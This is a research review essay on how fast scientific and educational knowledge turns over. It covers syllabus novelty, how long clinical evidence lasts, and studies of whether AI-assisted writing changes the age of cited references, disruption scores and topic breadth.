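Lecturers can add new material to a course without waiting for a publisher. Biasi and Ma (2022), in *The Education-Innovation Gap*, measured how close courses are to current research by comparing 1.7 million syllabuses from 767 US colleges and universities, dated 1998 to 2018, with 20 million journal articles.

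They first counted how often each syllabus and article used terms from a list of every keyword in the articles. They then gave more weight to terms that had been rare in earlier documents. A syllabus that mentioned machine learning in the early 2000s therefore gets credit for novelty, while "ordinary least squares", a statistical method in most econometrics courses, counts for little. Finally, they compared each syllabus with each article and scored their similarity from 0, for no terms in common, to 1, for the same terms in the same proportions. The education-innovation gap is

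gap = 100 × (average similarity to articles 13–15 years old) / (average similarity to articles 1–3 years old).

If a syllabus has an average similarity of 0.019 to the older articles and 0.020 to the recent ones, its gap is 95. A higher gap means older course content. An advantage over reference age is that the formula uses averages, so a rise in the number of new articles alone doesn't change the gap.

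The average gap was 95.3, so the typical course was slightly closer to recent research than to older work. As expected, introductory undergraduate courses had a larger gap (95.7) than graduate courses (94.7). Courses differed widely. Moving a syllabus from the oldest quarter to the newest would mean replacing about 200 of its terms, or 61% of the content of a median syllabus.

Differences between courses explained 33% of this variation and differences between instructors 25%, while fields explained only 4% and schools 2%. When a new instructor took over a course, its gap fell by about 0.1 in the same year, after showing no trend in the years before. Biasi and Ma equate this drop with replacing 2% of the syllabus, though their conversion elsewhere, 10% per point, would make it 1%. Gaps were also smaller when the instructor published more research.

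They conclude that instructors who teach a course for many years tend to leave its content alone. The flat trend before a change of instructor only loosely supports this, because they measured each course against others in the same field and year. The trend would also be flat if every instructor in a field updated at the same modest pace. Still, the drop suggests that part of L depends on how often universities replace instructors. If so, a wave of retirements could narrow the gap and a hiring freeze could widen it, even if the pace of research stayed the same.

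If research sped up and courses didn't, the gap between them should widen. Campo warns of this in *Education dimensions of MGI*, but offers no data. The paper is about materials science, where a US programme uses computer methods to find new materials faster. Biasi and Ma's measure would be a direct way to check for a widening gap, since it needs only current syllabuses and articles. Their data end in 2018, too early to show any effect of language models.

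### How long clinical evidence lasts

Much of the evidence doctors rely on reaches them through systematic reviews, which collect the studies on a question and often combine their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures and looked for signals that each needed updating. A signal could be a main result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or new information about harm.

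Of the reviews, 57 had a signal. The median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of reviews had one within two years, and 7% had one by the day they came out. Slow publishing explains some of these early signals, since only 4% of reviews had one within a year of the end of their search for studies. Reviews on cardiovascular topics went out of date fastest, at 2.7 times the rate of the others.

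A signal shows that the evidence has changed, but the concepts may stay the same. If a drug turns out to cut the risk of a stroke by 10% rather than 20%, doctors may prescribe something else, but they will still think about strokes the same way.

The dates of review updates are no better than textbook editions for measuring how quickly knowledge changes. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 8,477 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews many doctors treat as the gold standard. They found that 64.3% had never been updated. Among the rest, the median interval between updates was 57.2 months, nearly five years. A review without an update may still be current if nobody has published an important new study. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, a study of Cochrane reviews on pregnancy and childbirth, cites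 earlier findings that only 3% to 9% of updates changed a review's results and conclusions. This is far below the 57% of reviews with a signal in Shojania's sample, probably in part because some of those signals would not have changed the main conclusion.

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, studied conclusions over a much longer period. They took the main conclusion from each of 474 articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. Six liver specialists, who didn't know when or where each conclusion had appeared, judged whether it was still true, obsolete or false. They considered 60% still true in 2000, 19% obsolete and 21% false, and the half-life of a conclusion was 45 years. This method follows a dated sample of conclusions, so it doesn't need the complete list of a field's knowledge that Machlup's half-life would require.

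Almost half of the conclusions that had not lasted were obsolete but not false, so a measure that counted only refuted claims would have missed them. Conclusions from meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies, were less durable than others. After 20 years, 57% survived, compared with 85% from randomised trials and 87% from non-randomised studies. But the meta-analyses all dated from 1980 or later, while the other studies went back to 1945, so the difference may come from the period and not the method. If so, more recent conclusions were not lasting as long as older ones.

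The half-life is uncertain. The first analysis treated every failed conclusion as if it had lasted until 2000, so a claim from 1950 that doctors had dropped by 1960 counted as surviving for 50 years. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010), in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, estimated when each conclusion had failed, updated the assessments to 2009 and again reported a half-life of 45 years.

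However, that update fits poorly with a steady half-life of 45 years. At that rate, about 37 of the 285 conclusions still true in 2000 would have failed by 2009, but only three had. The conclusions that had lasted until 2000 may have been unusually durable, or the specialists, who started from their earlier verdicts, may have been reluctant to change them.

Poynard's half-life is about eight times as long as Shojania's 5.5 years, largely because the two groups counted different things. A conclusion that a treatment works can hold for decades while estimates of how well it works keep changing. Poynard's approach comes closer to measuring conceptual turnover, though many of the conclusions concern single treatments rather than the ideas behind them.

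### Living reviews and AI-assisted textbooks

Continuously updated reviews, often called living reviews, could give much more frequent data. Ordinary reviews quickly fall behind. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* reports that three years after a review of animal models of neuropathic pain, a new search found 11,000 more publications to screen. AI tools can speed up this screening, which could let reviewers publish new versions far more often. But counting versions would mostly measure how many studies come out, so to track turnover over time, researchers would have to record when the conclusions change.

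It is unclear whether a usable series of this kind exists for 2025 and 2026. Li and colleagues' Cochrane data end in 2024 and combine all 22 years, so they don't show whether updates have sped up. Li and colleagues expect AI to help with new reviews but are less certain that it will speed up updates, because reviewers still have to fit new evidence into an existing synthesis and reassess its conclusions.

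It is equally unclear for AI-assisted textbooks, and some proposals would make a series harder to compile. EDUCAUSE Review's *From Personalized to Precision Learning* (2025) proposes a "computed curriculum", in which AI fits the material to each student's knowledge, interests and goals. Two students on the same course might read different explanations, and researchers would have no shared edition to compare with the last one. They could still track what the exam requires every student to know, but as Paz Sabugo's book shows, students can learn that by heart.

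## Do papers written with AI cite newer work?

Textbooks and clinical reviews don't yet show whether AI is changing conceptual turnover, but every new paper comes with a reference list. In two large studies, authors who showed more signs of writing with AI cited newer work than other authors did. But when researchers asked language models to choose references, the models chose older work than human authors had.

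### The first large estimate

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three archives: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law).

To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the words in the two versions. If a later abstract looked enough like the rewritten ones, they counted it as AI-assisted. They classed an author as an adopter from the first such abstract onward.

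They then compared how adopters' papers changed after that date with how similar non-adopters' papers changed over the same period. If the adopters' median reference age fell from 7.0 to 6.7 years while the non-adopters' rose from 7.5 to 7.6, the estimated effect would be −0.4 years, unaffected by the half-year gap at the start.

| Archive | Preprints | Change in adopters' output | Change in median reference age |
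|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1.2 million | +36% | −0.44 years |
| bioRxiv | 221,000 | +53% | −0.22 years |
| SSRN | 676,000 | +60% | −0.42 years |

Overall, adopters' references became 0.38 years (about four and a half months) younger. Adopters also cited 12% more books, and the works they cited had slightly fewer citations than before. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI is leading authors to a broader range of earlier work instead of back to the famous papers.

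An effect of 0.38 years is small. Works cited in American papers are on average about three months older than those cited in British papers, according to *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. Larivière and colleagues found that the age of cited work in the natural sciences rose by about 2.5 years between 1955 and 2004, so the adopters' change would undo roughly seven years' worth of that rise.

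A small change to a reference list can also move the median this far. If a list has 40 references with a median age of 6.9 years, spread as in the simple model of growth and ageing, adding one or two recent papers would lower the median by about 0.38 years. The author could do this without dropping any older work, so the result is weak evidence that adopters are replacing the ideas they rely on.

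The output figures are open to doubt. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) reports a challenge to how Kusumegi and colleagues dated adoption. An author who usually posts one paper a month but posts three in a good month has three chances to trigger the detector in that good month. The recorded adoption date therefore tends to fall in a productive period, and the method finds a rise in output even in placebo tests. Contaldi also found that arXiv submissions outside computer science kept growing at about 8% a year from 2022 to 2025, close to their historical rate. A large effect on a minority of authors is still possible, but this steady growth makes it less plausible.

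The result for references is less vulnerable to this problem, because posting more papers doesn't in itself make their references newer. But if authors often start posting more when they take up a new topic, the new topic might change their references at the same time.

Kusumegi and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on detecting AI use in prose. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. The researchers used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers to compare readers who arrived from Bing with those who arrived from Google, before and after the change. The median age of the papers Bing users opened fell by 0.18 years relative to Google users. Bing users also opened books 26% more often and opened less-cited papers.

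Selection is less of a worry here because Microsoft chose the date, although readers still chose their search engine. The test measures what people opened, which may differ from what they cited. It also counts every visit from Bing, including those from ordinary searches, so the effect on people who used the chatbot could have been larger than 0.18 years.

### Authors who already cited newer work

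Authors who take up AI may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their references. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, examined what these authors had cited before AI tools were widely available. They followed 71,133 authors who had published at least one first-authored paper in English every year from 2023 to September 2026.

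They used a similar detector on abstracts, but compared each author's results with a statistical model's prediction. The model estimated how likely each abstract was to show signs of AI, based on the author's field, country, career length, past output and team size, and on how much the author's abstracts from before 2023 resembled AI text. For example, if the model gave each of an author's four abstracts a 60% chance, the author had fewer signs of AI than expected if the detector flagged two (50%) and more if it flagged three (75%).

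Chen and colleagues then compared two groups of authors. Authors in the low-AI group had fewer signs of AI use than expected in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026, while those in the high-AI group had at least as many as expected in both periods. In the high-AI group, the mean reference age fell from 9.75 years before 2023 to 9.01 in 2025–2026. In the low-AI group, it barely changed, from 10.50 to 10.60.

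| Gap between the two groups | Before 2023 | 2023–2024 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reference age (higher in the low-AI group) | 0.75 years | 1.47 years | 1.59 years |
| Median reference age (higher in the low-AI group) | 0.52 years | 1.16 years | 1.29 years |
| Share of references up to seven years old (higher in the high-AI group) | 2.0 points | 5.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Share of references the author had cited before (higher in the low-AI group) | 3.2 points | 6.7 points | 7.9 points |

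Nearly half of the latest gap in mean reference age therefore existed before 2023. Someone who only compared AI-assisted papers with other papers from 2025 would attribute the whole gap to AI, even though the authors who used AI were already citing newer work. As Chen and colleagues point out, AI-assisted papers could have newer references even if no author had changed their citation habits.

Kusumegi and colleagues avoid this error by comparing each author with their own past, but their method can't correct for differences in how authors' citation habits were already changing. Suppose the work cited by authors who later adopted AI was already getting newer by 0.2 years annually, while the other authors' citation habits stayed the same. Over two years the gap would widen by 0.4 years, about the size of the reported effect, even if AI had no effect. They acknowledge that authors chose whether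 and when to adopt AI, and that their study doesn't establish cause.

In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists...*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) studied more than two million biomedical papers and found that AI-assisted writing increased more when the corresponding author had been publishing for less than 15 years. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports that professors cite steadily younger literature between the ages of 28 and 40 and steadily older literature after that. If most AI adopters are under 40 and most non-adopters are over 40, the ages of the two groups' references would diverge even if AI had no effect on what they cite.

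Career stage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Chen and colleagues still found it after adjusting for career length. *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) found that senior authors cite more of the old foundational works but generally don't fall behind their junior colleagues. Liu, He and colleagues also found faster uptake among authors who had published AI research before 2023. Those authors were working with a young, fast-growing literature, which would make their references newer whatever tools they used.

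Chen and colleagues' data can't show whether the two groups were already diverging, because their earliest figure averages everything each group had published before 2023. Some of the fall from 9.75 years may have happened by 2022. Wahle and colleagues found that authors across many fields began citing old work less after 2019. Most of the widening also appears in the 2023–2024 figures, which include papers that authors had largely finished before chatbots were in common use.

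Haochuan Cui and colleagues argued in 2026 that American scientists began citing older literature because the United States ended mandatory retirement in 1994. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* replies that these scientists' references had been getting older long before 1994. Likewise, to attribute the fall in reference age to AI, researchers would need to show that the fall began, or at least sped up, when authors started using it.

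The division of authors into AI users and non-users is also imprecise. Among authors who showed fewer signs of AI than expected in 2023–2024, scores from that period explained only 2.4% of the variation in 2025 scores. Scores also depended on which model wrote the sample AI texts. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Qwen2.5 nearly doubled the average score. If the detector often puts authors in the wrong group, the true gap between users and non-users could be wider than the measured one. The detector may also partly pick up a writing style that is more common in specialties that cite newer work.

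Even so, selection on fixed habits can't explain why the gap doubled, because the high-AI group's references changed while the low-AI group's hardly did. AI is a plausible cause of that change, but so is a move into newer topics.

### What models cite when they choose

Neither study observed who or what chose the references. An author might have used a chatbot only to correct the English. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had models choose the references.

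The researchers took 1,746 papers from three leading language-processing conferences held in 2025 and removed sentences containing citations, one at a time. They gave a model the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year, and asked it to write a replacement sentence citing as many real papers as the original. They did this for almost 64,000 sentences with each of six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and compared the models' suggestions with the human authors' citations.

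The models suggested older papers than the human authors cited, and the gap depended on the purpose of the citation. When human authors contrasted their work with someone else's, for example to say that an earlier method fell short, they cited papers that were 2.25 years old on average. The models' choices for these citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. When human authors cited a paper to support a claim, it was 2.93 years old on average, and the gap between their choices and the models' was smaller.

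The models also favoured highly cited papers. The works they cited in support of a claim had up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. This preference was much weaker for contrasting citations, where two of the models chose less-cited papers than the humans did.

These human authors cited very recent work, probably in large part because their field has grown so fast. Contaldi found that arXiv submissions in language processing grew by 44% a year from 2022 to late 2025. If a field had always grown at that rate, the simple model would give a mean reference age of about 2.4 years, even if interest in a paper faded by only 5% a year. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested only this field, and AI models may fall less far behind human authors in fields that grow more slowly.

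The most obvious reason the models chose older papers is that their training data contained little or none of the latest work available to the human authors. Liu, Chen and colleagues used papers posted after the models' training data ended, so that no model could have memorised the answers.

To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024, which all the models could have known. The gap between models and humans was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for the others. This is good evidence that models handle contrasting citations differently, but weaker evidence of how much older their choices would be overall if they knew the recent literature as well as the authors did.

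Invented references complicate the comparison further. The researchers could match only 40% to 82% of the suggested works to a real publication, depending on the model, and they excluded the rest. When they checked 100 of GPT-5.1's unmatched titles, 79 were either made up or garbled versions of real ones.

Leaving out non-existent references may have made the models' choices look older. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to suggest references for 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021. Its suggestions were more recent than the papers' own references, but only because the non-existent ones had recent dates. The real works it suggested had the same median year as the papers' own references.

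GPT-4o also preferred highly cited work. Over 60% of the real papers it suggested were among the top 1% most cited for their field and year, more than twice the share among the authors' references. The models preferred highly cited papers in both experiments, but they preferred old papers only in the experiment where they had no knowledge of the newest ones. That missing knowledge may explain this difference, but the experiments also differed in their fields, models and tasks.

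### Explanations that fit the evidence

The findings are compatible if the younger references in AI-assisted papers don't come from the models' memory. Authors could be using AI to write while choosing the references themselves, perhaps with more time to read new papers. Nobody has tested this directly. A test would require records of which sources authors consulted and which a tool suggested.

Authors may also be finding newer work through AI search tools, which look up papers instead of recalling them. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers changed only the dates attached to passages in search results, then had seven models reorder the results. All seven moved passages with newer dates up the list, and the average year of the top ten results rose by as much as 4.8 years. Larger models showed less of this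 bias.

AI tools may also find a larger share of recent papers because older ones are harder to reach. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles mentioning the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier search by hand had found 102. Together, the tools found 78% of the articles published from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

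Much of the difference came from access. When the researchers logged in through a university library, OpenAI's Codex found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onwards. Anthropic's Claude Code still found 93% of the recent articles but 39% of those from before 2000.

The Bing test also fits this explanation, since readers opened newer papers after the search engine gained a chatbot. No one has tested whether the adopters in Kusumegi and colleagues' study used such tools to find their references. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search in one test, but they reported only how critical its citations were, not how old the cited papers were.

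A simpler possibility is that AI shortens the time between choosing references and posting the paper. If an author gathers the literature at the start and takes 18 months to finish, every reference is 18 months older by the time the paper appears. Finishing four and a half months sooner would make the same list of references 0.38 years younger. If the 36% rise in output on arXiv came entirely from finishing each paper faster, each would take about 26% less time, which would save four and a half months on a paper that used to take 17 months.

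Faster writing would be the explanation least relevant to conceptual turnover, because the authors' ideas would be no newer. It is untested, and it can't account for the Bing result, which is about what people read. Its effect would resemble that of preprint servers on references in astronomy.

More output could also lower reference age because authors who publish more have more recent papers of their own to cite. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' sample, between 7% and 10% of human citations went to the authors' own work or that of direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% for any model. No one has measured how much of the change in adopters' references comes from self-citation, though it would be easy to recalculate their reference age without self-citations.

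AI-assisted papers may also have longer reference lists. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 69,209 health informatics papers, found that AI-assisted papers cite more works and a wider range of topics than other recent papers. If most of the extra references are recent, the median age of the references will fall even though the papers still cite the same older works. Bekkerman and colleagues found that reference lists were growing in all five disciplines they studied, and that the growth had recently sped up in the health and life sciences.

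An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest randomly assigning AI assistance to authors working on comparable writing tasks, and recording which sources they consult, which they cite and how they use them. Random assignment would remove the differences in earlier habits, and the records would show whether AI changed what authors read or only how they wrote it up.

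### What a jump in output does to reference age

AI can also make a field's references younger by speeding up the field's growth. Contaldi reports that arXiv received 30% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Growth accelerated between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after the release of models that could work on long tasks by themselves. In mathematics, submissions in September 2026 were about double those of a year earlier.

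In the simple model's first example, growth and ageing are both 5% a year and the median reference age is 6.9 years. About 18 of every 100 references are to papers from the last two years. If output jumps to 40% above its trend and stays there for two years, and authors still cite each paper at the same rate for its age, those 18 references become 25 and the total rises from 100 to 107.

The new median is the age with half of the 107 references on either side. The older half consists entirely of references to papers from before the jump, whose numbers haven't changed, so the median m satisfies

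100 × e^(−0.1m) = 107/2, which gives m ≈ 6.2 years.

The median falls by 0.7 years, almost twice the effect that Kusumegi and colleagues found among adopters, even though ideas are ageing no faster than before. If output stayed 40% above its old trend, the median would keep falling for about five years, to 5.4, and then slowly return to 6.9 as the extra papers aged.

The actual surge has been too short to lower the median that much. From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions without a computer science listing ran 17% above trend, and those in mathematics ran 27% above. With the same starting median, ten months at those levels would lower it by only about 0.1 and 0.2 years, respectively. The effect will grow if the surge continues, though since October 2026 arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

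A jump in output would therefore distort any field-wide series, and researchers would have to subtract it before looking for faster turnover. But it can't explain a gap between two groups of authors who have the same new papers to choose from. Faster growth should narrow such a gap. In the simple model, if one group loses interest in papers at 5% a year and the other at 6%, the median ages of the papers they cite differ by 0.6 years when output grows at 5% and by only 0.3 years when it grows at 10%. Chen and colleagues instead found that the gap had widened.

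The argument fails if adopters and other authors draw on different literatures. Kusumegi and colleagues left out preprints in core AI subjects, and Chen and colleagues adjusted for each author's field, but specialties within a field can grow at very different rates. Within computer science, Contaldi found growth of 24% a year overall and 47% in the AI category. If one adopter in six had moved from a topic growing at 5% a year to one growing at 10%, the median age of cited work, averaged across adopters, would have fallen by about 0.38 years. Comparing adopters with other authors who made the same change of topic would show how much of the effect remains.

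## Is AI changing which ideas are taken up and which are dropped?

In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) used later citations to compute disruption scores for about two million papers from 2021 to 2024, many of them biomedical. From 2023, papers with more AI-like text had higher scores, which could mean that they were displacing the work they built on.

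Other evidence suggests that AI keeps existing ideas in use, by drawing scientists towards topics with plenty of data or by improving the predictions of theories they might otherwise abandon.

### A link that changed direction

Yan and Ni estimated how much of each paper's text resembled the output of a language model. They compared papers by the same author in the same field, so lasting differences between authors can't explain the result. For each year, they estimated how much the disruption score would differ between a paper with no AI-like text and one that consisted entirely of it. They did the same for the breadth of a paper's sources, measured by entropy, which is zero if all the references belong to one field and rises as they spread across more fields.

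| Papers from | Link between AI-like text and disruption | Link between AI-like text and breadth of sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −0.165 | 1.277 |
| 2022 | −0.002 | 1.225 |
| 2023 | 0.274 | 0.739 |
| 2024 | 0.335 | 0.455 |

The disruption figures use citations from the first 18 months after publication. Windows of 12 and 24 months gave a similar pattern.

Few papers consist almost entirely of AI-like text. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* that the average share of AI-like text in the same archive rose from 5% in 2021 to 19% in 2025. At the 2024 rate, this rise of 14 percentage points would go with an increase of about 0.047 in the disruption score (0.14 × 0.335).

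Yan and Ni used a simplified version of the index, (F − B)/(F + B), which leaves out R, the number of later papers that cite the focal paper's references but not the focal paper itself. An increase of 0.047 in this version means that out of every 100 papers citing the focal paper, two or three fewer also cite its references.

The timing of the rise only partly fits ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because about a third of the total rise came between 2021 and 2022, when few authors could have been writing with a language model. Yan and Ni ran a placebo test on the papers from those two years and found a change of only 0.001. That is hard to reconcile with the change of 0.163 in their yearly figures, since both use the same kind of model and the same 18-month window.

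The weaker link with breadth may have little to do with what AI users cite. In 2021 and 2022, the detector was mostly picking up a human writing style that happened to be more common in papers with broad sources. Once authors of every kind began using chatbots, AI-like text became a less reliable sign of the kind of paper it appeared in, so the link would have weakened even if AI didn't change what anyone cited. But this dilution would only pull a negative link towards zero, so it can't explain why the link with disruption became strongly positive.

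A rise in disruption without broader sourcing isn't unusual, since more novel papers tend to be less disruptive. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025), a study of 41 million papers, reports that the share with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the share it classed as novel rose from nearly 20% to over 50%.

### The problem of obscure references

A paper can get a higher disruption score just by citing works that hardly anyone else cites. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the focal paper and 20 cite it along with some of its references. The simplified score is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. If the focal paper had cited a few obscure works in place of well-known ones, ten of those 20 later papers might share no references with it, and the score would be (70 − 10)/80, or 0.75. The score would rise even though the paper had not displaced the well-known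 works, which later authors would still rely on as much as before.

A small shift of this kind would be enough to produce Yan and Ni's result. Suppose the focal paper has 40 references, and a later paper that cites it is equally likely to cite each of them, independently. For a quarter of the later papers to cite at least one, as in the example, each reference needs a 0.72% chance of being cited. If that chance fell to 0.64%, the score would rise by 0.047. This would only require AI-assisted authors to choose references about a tenth less popular. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI began citing works with slightly fewer citations.

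They also found that adopters cited newer work, which should have the opposite effect and lower the score, because recent papers attract more citations over the next year or two. Longer reference lists would lower it too, so the net effect is unclear.

Invented references could raise a paper's measured disruption further. A database can't match a work that doesn't exist, so no later paper can count as citing it. If a chatbot replaced some of a paper's real references with invented ones, the paper would seem to build on less earlier work than it did. If it replaced all of them, the paper would have no recorded references, which is the flaw that Holst and colleagues found behind much of the reported long-term decline in disruption.

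Yan and Ni chose not to control for the length of reference lists, because the lists are part of how the index works and a control might remove some of what they wanted to measure. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection. Controlling for length wouldn't answer it either, since the problem is how popular the references are. A better check would score each paper only against its most cited reference. If papers with more AI-like text still displaced those works, obscure references could not be the reason.

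The simplified index is also a weaker measure of turnover because it omits R, so it can't show whether the rest of the field kept using the older works. Yan and Ni report that the full index gives the same conclusions and correlates with the simplified one at about 0.95. But a window of two years or less is short for a score that can take ten years to settle. Yan and Ni also caution that their study can't establish cause.

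### Are scientists converging on the same topics?

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines AI as a research method, such as a neural network that classifies medical scans, rather than as a writing aid. The latest version covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts classed 310,957 of the papers (0.75%) as using AI.

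Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier. Much of the gap in output and citations probably reflects which scientists take up AI. When Hao and colleagues matched scientists with similar early careers, those who adopted AI in their third year were publishing only 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations by their tenth year.

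Hao and colleagues measured how wide a range of topics the research covers. They turned each paper into an embedding, the kind of numerical summary that Berkes and Gaetani used for biomedical concepts. In each discipline they repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, and measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for the AI papers. The AI papers covered a narrower range in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

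Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other. Among ten papers, which form 45 pairs, that is equivalent to seven linked pairs instead of nine. In a lively new field, papers that cite the same earlier work often cite each other too, because researchers are developing an idea together. Hao and colleagues call the groups they found "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular result but pay little attention to one another.

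The main explanation proposed for AI's uneven spread across topics is that AI needs data. Topics whose papers mentioned data more often had a larger share of AI research, and the correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost none of the difference between topics.

These results show that AI papers resemble one another more than other papers do, but not that science as a whole has narrowed. Papers that share a method usually have more in common than papers with different methods, so it would be fairer to compare AI papers with papers that use another common technique, such as electron microscopy. AI papers also make up under 1% of the total, too few to narrow science much by themselves.

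Hao and colleagues found lower disruption scores for AI papers, whereas Yan and Ni found higher scores for papers with more AI-like text. Both results can be correct, because a chemist who uses a chatbot to write up an ordinary experiment produces AI-like text but not AI research. Hao and colleagues also compared different papers across several decades, while Yan and Ni followed the same authors over four years.

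Zheng and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Yan and Ni's, found that scientists have explored more fields since language models became common. They followed 775,323 scientists, mainly in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in a field that was new to them, compared with 30.4% in 2022. The average scientist's papers covered 2.8 fields a year, up from 2.3 and about 16% above the earlier trend.

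Some of this increase may come from how Zheng and colleagues chose the scientists. Each had to have at least three papers in the archive from 2023 to 2025, and people who publish a lot in a given period tend to cover more fields. The rise remained when Zheng and colleagues controlled for the number of papers, so the selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

Scientists with more AI-like writing already worked in more fields than others before 2023, and the gap then widened. Zheng and colleagues suggest that exploratory scientists were more likely to take up AI, which may then have reinforced their tendency to explore. Chen and colleagues found much the same pattern in the age of cited references.

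The sharpest disagreement with Hao and colleagues is about whether research is becoming more concentrated. They found that AI papers had narrower coverage in work from 2023 onwards too, though they call that evidence preliminary. Zheng and colleagues found that papers in the major fields became more evenly spread across some 3,000 topics after 2022. The first study compares AI papers with other papers and the second follows scientists over time, so AI papers could be clustering together while the rest of science spreads out.

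The same decision can also look different in the two studies. A doctor who starts using language models to analyse hospital records may be moving into a distant field, which Zheng and colleagues would count as exploration. If thousands of doctors do the same, Hao and colleagues would see research concentrating on one kind of problem.

Neither study shows which ideas scientists have dropped. A scientist can enter a new field and apply old ideas there, and scientists working on a crowded topic can still develop a new theory.

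### Fast turnover in tools

Some of the tools scientists use are being replaced quickly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them. A classifier identified 22,504 of those papers as having used a model in their research rather than only mentioning one. Trišović defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays at or above half its peak. If 400 papers use a model in its peak year, its lifespan is the period in which at least 200 papers a year use it.

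With each later year of release, models peaked 27% sooner. Those from 2019 peaked after about four years and those from 2023 after about a year and a half. Lifespans also shortened by 23% with each year of release, so a 2023 model would last about a third as long as a 2019 one.

The estimates for the newest models are unreliable because the data stop at the end of 2025, so a model from 2023 has at most three yearly counts. Trišović fitted a curve that can pass exactly through any three points, then used it to estimate when use would fall below half the peak. The trend was slightly weaker but still present when the analysis included only models that had been out for longer.

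Replacing a tool doesn't necessarily replace a concept. A psychologist who switches to a newer language model for sorting survey answers still has the same question and the same theory. A better test of conceptual turnover is whether a new tool changes the questions researchers ask or the explanations they accept. The microscope changed accepted explanations when it helped to establish that germs cause disease, but most upgrades from one language model to the next probably don't change either the questions or the explanations.

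Papers that introduce language models are among the most cited in many fields. As new models replace old ones on a list of top papers, turnover will look high even if the field's theories haven't changed. Researchers could avoid this by counting all the language models that do the same job as one entry.

Fast turnover in tools could still affect understanding. Trišović warns of a "capability treadmill", in which scientists move on to a new model before they have learned to use the last one reliably. The data don't show whether this is happening, because they record when scientists use a model but not how long it takes scientists to master it.

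### The case that AI entrenches old theories

If AI improves a theory's predictions, scientists may keep the theory for longer even if it is wrong. In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI models to the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth added small extra circles to the orbits whenever a prediction failed. Their model became so accurate that its predictions gave them little reason to abandon it. The Sun-centred model won because it was simpler.

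Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, worry that AI will give every field its own version of epicycles, which let astronomers predict the positions of planets using a mistaken, Earth-centered theory. They describe an experiment in which an AI model trained on ten million planetary orbits predicted orbits very well without learning the law of gravity.

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (2026), Djajadikerta calls the likely result "hypernormal science", in which predictions within existing theories keep improving while the ability to ask new kinds of questions weakens. One of his examples is William Farr, who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1849 and found they were highest on low ground. Farr blamed bad air, which he thought collected there, but low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI model trained on Farr's records might have predicted which districts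 the next outbreak would hit, but could not have discovered a germ in the water, because the records contained nothing about germs.

This example shows the limits of the data more than the limits of AI. Farr had the same records and also drew the wrong conclusion, and establishing the cause took microscopes and laboratory cultures. The argument is strong against systems that only fit existing data, but weaker against those that can propose a new measurement or run an experiment.

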